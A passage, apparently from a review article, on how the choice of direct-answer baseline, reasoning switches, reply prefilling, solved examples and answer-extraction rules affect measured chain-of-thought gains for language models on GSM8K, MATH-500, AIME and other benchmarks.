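| GPT-5.4 | closed | 100.0 | −22.7 | 99.8 | −28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 0.0 | +11.0 | 0.0 | +12.6 |

Models that followed the instruction to give only the answer lost accuracy, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B, which ignored it, lost almost none. Gemini's row is hard to interpret because its reasoning cannot be turned off completely, and the researchers did not count a reply as bare if the service reported hidden reasoning. Gemini's rise in accuracy may also partly reflect formatting, because it boxed its answers less often than the other models across the study.

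GPT-5.4 gave only the answer almost every time it was asked to, so for that model, requesting an answer-only baseline is nearly as strict as forcing one. Qwen4-Max, also a closed model, wrote long answers to about three-quarters of similar requests. The prompts differed, but the contrast suggests that compliance depends more on how the developer trained the model than on whether the model is open or closed.

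Lei and colleagues also tested the prompt "Think step by step" with built-in reasoning off. Compared with the question-only prompt, it changed the three Qwen3 models' accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.8 points on the two benchmarks. Compared with the stricter prompt, it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 49.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.1 for the 4B model, and lowered it by 0.6 for the 235B model. All three scored above 90% when they wrote out their steps, but only the 32B model usually followed the stricter prompt's instruction not to. The differences therefore don't show that only medium-sized models need chain of thought.

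Models reason unprompted more often in mathematics than in other subjects, partly because they have to produce the answer themselves. With built-in reasoning off, the same models reasoned visibly in only 5.2% of replies to yes-or-no questions and 45.6% of replies to multiple-choice questions. To test the effect of question form separately from content, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice problems with numeric answers, then rewrote them to ask either whether a proposed answer was correct or for the number itself. The model gave a bare answer to 10.5% of the multiple-choice questions, 62.5% of those proposing an answer, and none of those asking for the number. Its accuracy was 77.8%, 78.9% and 52.6%, respectively.

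### Turning built-in reasoning off and on

The switch that turns built-in reasoning on or off is a weak control because of how developers train models to use it. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied models that can answer with or without a separate reasoning stage. Qwen3-8B scored 82.9% on MATH-500 with the stage off, using an average of 958 tokens per reply, and 92.8% with it on, using 4,384.

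A judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies that three sizes of Qwen3 wrote with thinking mode off. But the researchers' example prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, so those replies probably followed the prompt. The result shows that turning thinking mode off does not prevent written reasoning, but it does not show that the models ignored a request for only the answer. The researchers also counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", and described the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which used none, as answering without reasoning. Its replies averaged 703 tokens, which is enough for a full solution, so the count detects second-guessing but misses ordinary working.

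Their training experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 80,000 mathematics examples. A copy trained only on ordinary solutions scored 53.1% on MATH-500 with 430 tokens per reply. Another was trained on a mixture of ordinary solutions and long chains of thought, with a switch between the two styles. Even when set to the ordinary style, it averaged 2,971 tokens per reply and scored 77.4%, so learning to reason at length had also changed its ordinary replies.

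Developers can reduce this leakage. In another comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a model on long chains of thought first and then on the mixture, using 140,000 examples instead of 80,000. With the switch off, its replies on MATH-500 fell from about 1,090 tokens to about 590, while accuracy stayed near 63%. How much a model reasons when asked only for the answer therefore depends partly on training decisions, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

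Ariel and colleagues also measured the gain from turning on built-in reasoning in eight panel models, seven of them from the Qwen family. On MATH-500 the models averaged 39.6% when forced to answer, 53.3% when asked for the answer, 85.5% with built-in reasoning and 90.2% with the trigger phrase. Built-in reasoning therefore added 32.2 points over requested answers and 45.9 over forced ones. On GSM8K, changing the baseline reversed the order of 11 of the 28 model pairs.

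The length limit explains why the trigger phrase appears to beat built-in reasoning. The researchers cut off replies at 30,720 tokens and marked the unfinished ones wrong. Five models reached the limit on fewer than 2% of MATH-500 problems, and averaged 96.7% with built-in reasoning and 89.0% with the phrase. The other three reached it on 25% to 39% of problems, and averaged 66.8% with built-in reasoning and 92.3% with the phrase.

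### Side effects of starting the reply

Starting a model's reply for it gives a steadier direct-answer baseline than asking for only the answer, but it can change more than whether the model reasons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 requests, yet it scored 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when Ariel and colleagues started the reply. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rose from 46.3% to 55.9%. The looser marking rule credited unboxed answers, so missing boxes can't explain either rise.

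*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports a similar effect on multiple-choice tests. Starting the reply with fixed text raised accuracy for every model and benchmark, while similar guidance in the prompt helped little or inconsistently. The paper attributes this to the fixed text making an option letter the most likely next token, when the model might otherwise begin with another word. Fixed text could also make a number the most likely next token, but nobody has shown that this explains the results for the two Qwen models.

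Writing the start of a model's reply for it can also produce odd answers. Lei and colleagues began replies with "The answer is" and an open box, as in a forced baseline, but allowed up to 8,192 more tokens and marked only what the model put in that first box. In mathematics, the average accuracy of the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. DeepSeek left the box empty, unclosed or unreadable to the marking program in about 23% of its replies to these problems. Qwen3-4B kept reasoning after the box in 98.9% of its replies.

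Qwen3-235B sometimes wrote its calculations inside the box, such as "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" for one GSM8K problem. The 16-token limit in the experiment by Ariel and colleagues prevents long explanations after the box, but a short sum may still fit inside it, so a forced baseline can contain a little reasoning.

Such side effects account for only a small part of the reversals. Leaving out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the panel model they affected most, reduced the share of reversed pairs on MATH-500 from 21% to 18%.

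### Where the correction fails

The correction did not work on HotpotQA. Chain of thought adds little there, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so small differences between the baselines changed the order of models. Switching baseline reversed 21% of model pairs, as in mathematics, but even with the same baseline, two templates disagreed on 13%.

Answer length was also a poor sign of reasoning on that benchmark, because many correct answers are names longer than 16 tokens. Only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step, so multiplying by 1 − *w* shrank the gains of models that had only written out a long name. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens didn't help, because it missed 87% of the answers that contained reasoning.

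### Choosing between the baselines

Ariel and colleagues argue that neither baseline suits every purpose, and that a team should measure gains under the kind of request it will use. Some developers no longer let users turn reasoning off in their flagship models, so how an evaluator obtains the direct answer matters even more.

To estimate the effect of choosing the wrong baseline, the researchers imagined a team that can use chain of thought for only a third of its models and picks the ones with the largest gains. If the team measures gains over forced answers but then runs its models with a request for the bare answer, the chosen models would gain 13.1 points less on average on MATH-500 than if it had used the requested baseline to choose. The opposite mistake reduced the gain by 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks.

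A team choosing models by their forced-baseline gains lost 13.2 points per chosen model on MATH-500 and 9.8 on GSM8K, compared with the best possible choice. Using corrected gains reduced these losses to 0.8 and 2.4. The correction takes little work because *w* requires only the lengths of the answers, and computing it on 50 mathematics questions gave almost the same values as the full run.

A team that does not yet know how it will run its models can use each baseline for half of its trial questions, which requires no extra model calls. On GSM8K, with 100 trial questions, this split reduced the worse of the two possible losses from 2.8 points to 1.8. It also helped on the other three benchmarks, including HotpotQA.

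## Models trained to reason before answering

In 2022 the trigger phrase got models to write steps they would otherwise have skipped. Developers have since trained most models to write those steps without it, so the phrase adds less. On GSM8K it still raised the accuracy of one instruction-tuned model from 2024 by 14 points, but raised two others by only about 2. Four open-weight reasoning models gained nothing from it in a 2026 test, although few of the questions were mathematical.

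### Three models of similar size

Pushkin and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are general-purpose instruction-tuned models, while Mathstral 7B is a Mistral model tuned for multi-step mathematics. All three predate the spread of reasoning models, so none has a separate reasoning stage. The researchers compared a baseline of the question alone with a condition in which they began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step".

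| Model | Question-only baseline (%) | With the phrase (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | +14.1 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | +2.3 | 20 |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | +2.3 | 14 |

Llama solved about 186 more problems with the phrase. The other two models solved about 30 more each, which is less than two standard errors for either, so chance could account for their gains. The phrase also removed a larger share of Llama's errors, so the fact that Llama started with more errors doesn't fully explain its larger gain.

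One problem shows how the phrase can help Llama. Someone pours 10 litres of an orange drink that is two-thirds water into 15 litres of a pineapple drink that is three-fifths water, but spills a litre of the orange drink. How much water is in the remaining 24 litres? The 9 litres of orange drink contain 6 litres of water and the pineapple drink contains 9, so the answer is 15 litres.

Given only the question, Mathstral worked through the drinks in order and got 15. Llama began its reply with "16 liters". Its explanation reached 15, then subtracted the spilled litre a second time, and returned to 16 after several more muddled steps. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the contrast, and they note that Llama sometimes writes good step-by-step solutions unprompted. Still, Llama's reply here is a clear example of the problem Reynolds and McDonell warned about in 2021, when they argued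 that reasoning can't help a model that has already given its answer.

If a reply begins with "Let's think step by step", it can't begin with an answer such as "16 liters", so the position of the phrase may matter as much as its wording. Khan and colleagues (2026) put the phrase at the end of the prompt, and no open model in their study, including Llama 3.1 8B, gained more than 8.1 points on GSM8K.

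Written steps can still be very useful to models that gain little from the phrase, such as Qwen and Mathstral. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 91.1% of 800 GSM8K problems with written steps and 23.1% without them. On MATH, it solved 84.3% with steps and 16.8% without. The scores without steps are about as low as those of models that have to answer at once. The phrase adds little for Qwen because the model usually writes the steps when given only the question.

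Pushkin and colleagues expect the phrase to become obsolete, as hand-designed features did once models learned better ones from data. They predict that a bare question will eventually do better than any prompt of this kind. In their results, however, the phrase still outperformed the bare question for all three models.

### Solved examples and a scoring fault

The same study tested the older method of putting solved examples in the prompt. The researchers drew 1 to 16 random examples from the GSM8K training problems, with or without an instruction on the answer format, and scored the replies in two ways. The table gives each model's best result. Picking the best of many settings on the test problems makes the examples look slightly more effective than they are.

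| Model | Question only (%) | Best with the dataset's solutions (%) | Phrase, no examples (%) | Best with the model's own solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 87.6 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 74.2 | 86.1 | 85.5 |

Examples from the dataset helped Llama about as much as the phrase did, probably because they also stopped it from answering before reasoning. They lowered Mathstral's score by nearly 10 points compared with the question alone. The loss disappeared when the examples were Mathstral's own solutions to training problems, written using the phrase. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that examples in an unfamiliar style distract a model that already has a good way of setting out its work.

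Some of the apparent benefit of examples comes from how answers are extracted. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when answers were extracted by looking for GSM8K's four hash signs and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number. Both scores were for the same solutions, but the hash-sign rule found no valid answer in 96.5% of them. With 16 examples, the hash-sign score rose to 81.1% because Qwen had learned where to put the hash signs, while the score with the follow-up prompt fell slightly to 84.5%.

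Xiang Cheng and colleagues found a related fault in widely used scoring software. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, they tested open instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and box its answer, so the baseline was zero-shot chain-of-thought, and the experiment measured the effect of adding solved examples.

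Two open-source evaluation tools, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, take the last number in a GSM8K reply as the answer, which works badly when the prompt asks for a boxed answer. If a model solved the problem about Natalia's clips, boxed 72, and then mentioned that she sold 48 in April, the software would read 48 and mark the correct solution wrong. Solved examples in the prompt hide this fault because each one ends with "So the answer is" and a number, and the model copies that ending.

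With the faulty rule, prompts with eight examples beat the zero-shot prompt. When Cheng and colleagues changed the rule to read the number in the box, the zero-shot prompt scored higher, but the comparison was uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. They then corrected the scores in every condition and compared seven ways of choosing the eight examples. For most models, on both benchmarks, the examples made no difference or lowered accuracy. Where examples helped on GSM8K, they raised accuracy by around 0.2 points, or two or three problems.

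Llama 3.1 70B had shown the same pattern in the 2024 study by Sprague and colleagues, where worked examples made its answers readable to the marking program.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Cheng and colleagues kept the old scoring rule and replaced parts of the examples with "xxx". Accuracy fell as they replaced more text, but it stayed above the uncorrected zero-shot score until they also removed the words "So the answer is", when it dropped back to that score. In the second, they replaced half the text of the examples with "XXX", and Qwen2.5-72B did as well as with clean examples or slightly better. They concluded that strong models largely ignore the examples and follow the instruction.

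Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model than those tested, generally worked better than the traditional examples, but in most settings they did not beat the zero-shot prompt. In one exception, Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on MATH with six Qwen2.5-Max examples than with the zero-shot prompt.

Weaker models are an exception. Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 all improved significantly with examples even after the correction. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which are smaller and newer than the two 7B models, did best without any. The 2022 finding that worked examples beat the phrase was probably right for the models available then.

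### Testing the phrase on reasoning models

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that asking reasoning models to think step by step improved accuracy marginally at best and made them take significantly longer. For other models, the same request raised average accuracy slightly but made answers more variable, so a model sometimes missed a question it would otherwise have got right.

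They asked each question 25 times and used two baselines, one that requested only the answer and one that gave only the question. They did not use a mathematics benchmark, so their results don't show how large the effect is on GSM8K or MATH. They concluded that the phrase helps most with older or smaller models that don't reason unprompted. Ariel and colleagues object that this ranking relies on the answer-only baseline, which shrinks the measured gain for any model that reasons even when asked not to. The objection is weaker for reasoning models, because they reason before answering under either baseline.

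A larger test followed in 2026. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets covering medicine, physics, industrial sensors and general knowledge, among other subjects. The baseline asked for the letter of the answer and nothing else, and the trigger phrase was "Let me think step by step." They ran two groups of models:

- **No reasoning requested:** eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families
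- **Reasoning on:** the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from Alibaba

| Group | Requested baseline (%) | With the phrase (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning requested | 48.3 | 52.7 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning on | 70.8 | 70.7 | −0.1 |

In the first group, the phrase beat the baseline in 59 of 80 combinations of model and dataset (paired test, p < 0.000001). Four more elaborate prompts that asked for reasoning gained between 3.9 and 4.7 points, with no significant differences among them. Repeating the question gained nothing, so a longer prompt alone is not enough. In the reasoning group, no prompt gained anything, and the phrase's difference of 0.1 points is well within chance.

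The comparison is well controlled but includes little mathematics. The only dataset devoted to mathematics was the 2025 AIME, whose 30 problems were given in multiple-choice form. In both groups, the best technique on the AIME was having the model write a background document before answering. That technique lowered average accuracy across the ten datasets in both groups, so its lead on 30 problems is probably luck.

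Preet and colleagues also left the closed reasoning models out of this part of the experiment because they couldn't keep the settings of a developer's service fixed across techniques, so the result covers only open models.

Imran Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested GPT-5, a closed reasoning model, on 1,317 GSM8K math problems. GPT-5 scored 94.0% when given only the question and 96.4% when the prompt also included the trigger phrase and a request to state the final answer clearly. The 31-problem difference is nearly three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

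The difference could still come from answer extraction. When a reply had neither a box nor the words "Final Answer:", the scoring program took the last number. In Khan's example, "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)", it would take 40 instead of 160. A reply to a bare question can easily end that way, while the other prompt asked for a clear final answer. A third prompt that required the words "Final Answer:" also scored 94.0%, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, that prompt also forbade the use of common sense, which led GPT-5 to reject the ordinary phrase "at the same price" as ambiguous.

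It is also unclear which model Khan tested. He calls it a preview version dated October 2024, whereas Preet and colleagues list GPT-5 with a date of August 2025. Because Khan tested only one model, in a single run, and its version is uncertain, his result is weak evidence that the phrase helps reasoning models in mathematics.

### The effect of turning reasoning on

Reasoning models have a built-in reasoning stage that does what the phrase "Let's think step by step" did in 2022, so the closest equivalent to the old experiment is to compare results with that stage on and off. Preet and colleagues did this with two closed models, again with a prompt that asked for only the letter of the answer. Turning reasoning on raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 61.2% to 73.9% and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 68.1% to 70.2%.

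They checked the logs to confirm that neither model used any reasoning tokens when the stage was off. The check was necessary because GPT-5 used them on 18.2% of questions even when the researchers had requested no reasoning. But the check covers only tokens from the separate reasoning stage. Claude could have written out its working in the visible reply, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and that would have raised its baseline. Preet and colleagues suggest a similar possible explanation for the sixfold difference between the two models. GPT-5.4's larger rise is consistent with Lei and colleagues' finding that it almost always gave a bare answer when asked for one.

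Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 reasoning tokens added 0.5 to 2.1 points across four closed models, much less than allowing reasoning in the first place did. The models used only 7% to 20% of the larger limit on average, so it did not constrain them on most questions.

### What developers advise and allow

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written when its reasoning models were o3 and o4-mini, advises against chain-of-thought prompts for these models and warns that "think step by step" "may not enhance performance (and can sometimes hinder it)". It also recommends first trying a prompt without solved examples. DeepSeek's developers found in 2025 that solved examples consistently made DeepSeek-R1 perform worse, according to Ariel and colleagues' list of published claims.

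Ariel and colleagues, citing the companies' documentation, report that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and now reject requests to turn reasoning off. Some Google models have worked this way for longer, and Preet and colleagues could find no setting that turns off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI controls reasoning through a setting called effort, which runs from "none" to "max" on models that accept the full range. As of November 2026, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol return an error when "none" is requested, and GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't support it either. Cheaper and older models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and the GPT-5.6 family, still accept "none".

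Open models are moving the same way, though less uniformly. The hosting company Together AI lists recent DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen models as hybrids that reason unless the user turns reasoning off. Another host, Tinfoil, says the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro always reason, although GLM-5.3 may answer a simple prompt without showing any reasoning.

| Models | Documented by | Can users turn reasoning off? |
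|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 family, GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | no |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 9B | Together AI | yes |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tinfoil | no |
| gpt-oss | Tinfoil | no, the lowest setting is "low" |

A flagship model told to "Give only the final answer" can still reason at length in hidden text before replying with a single number, so a baseline meant to measure direct answering may include reasoning. The length of the visible reply doesn't reveal this. OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning text, but it reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used, so an evaluator can tell whether the model reasoned.

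Keeping only the replies with zero reasoning tokens would not give a fair baseline. OpenAI says its models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks, so these replies would come mostly from the easier questions.

Hidden reasoning can also distort scores because its tokens count towards the length limit, so a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out with its reasoning models. Kojima and colleagues allowed 128 tokens for the reasoning in their GPT-3 experiments.

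If an open-weight model has no setting to turn reasoning off, an evaluator running it can still skip that stage by closing the reasoning section and beginning the final answer. He and colleagues did this after erasing the chains of four open reasoning models, and the models' MATH-500 scores fell by 52 to 60 points. With a closed model, this works only if the developer lets users write the start of the reply. Without that access, evaluators have no score without reasoning to compare against, so the same reasoning stage can produce a large measured gain in an open model and a gain that can't be measured in a closed one.

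### How much room MATH-500 and AIME leave

The best models score close to the maximum on both benchmarks. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Qwen4-Max scored 98.9% with the trigger phrase, even though its reasoning mode was off. By 2025, models had nearly solved the AIME, the invitational exam that sets the standard for MATH's hardest problems. OpenAI published the AIME scores for models that could use tools, meaning other software a model can call while it works.

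| Model | Access | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | closed | 95.2 | 98.4 |
| o4-mini | closed | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 96.6 | 97.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | open | 96.0 | 98.7 |

OpenAI has released several generations of models since o4-mini, so its current flagships probably have even less room to improve. The open models were within 2 points of o4-mini on the 2025 exam, or about half a problem. Tools make these scores less useful for studying written steps, because software can do some of the arithmetic that a model would otherwise write out. Some models may also have seen the problems in training. Preet and colleagues point out that the exam became public in February 2025, before several of the models they tested had finished training.

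Published AIME scores usually come only from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. The test prompts in *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) and *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) both include instructions to "reason step by step" and box the answer. Because the step-by-step instruction has become part of the standard test format, there is often no score without it from which to calculate a gain.

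Even with a baseline, a gain would be hard to detect. With a single run under each prompt, the phrase would have to correct at least six answers and spoil none for the gain to be significant at the 5% level in a paired test. Correcting five and spoiling none gives a p-value of 0.06. Six problems are 20 percentage points on one year's AIME, which has 30 problems, so a model that already scores above 80% could not show a significant gain. On MATH-500, six problems are only 1.2 points, but a model that solves 99% of the set makes just five mistakes, so it could not show a significant gain either.

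Running each prompt many times, as Meincke and colleagues did, would show more precisely how often a model solves each problem, but it would not add more problems that are difficult for the model.

Smaller models and harder problems leave more room for the phrase to improve accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 92.8% on MATH-500 with its reasoning stage on, missing about 36 problems. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro misses more than a fifth of the Olympiad-level problems in *MathNet*. A test on *MathNet* could compare prompts with and without the phrase at each effort setting, since the phrase might help a model at "low" even if it doesn't at "max". None of the experiments on reasoning models described here varied both the phrase and the effort setting.
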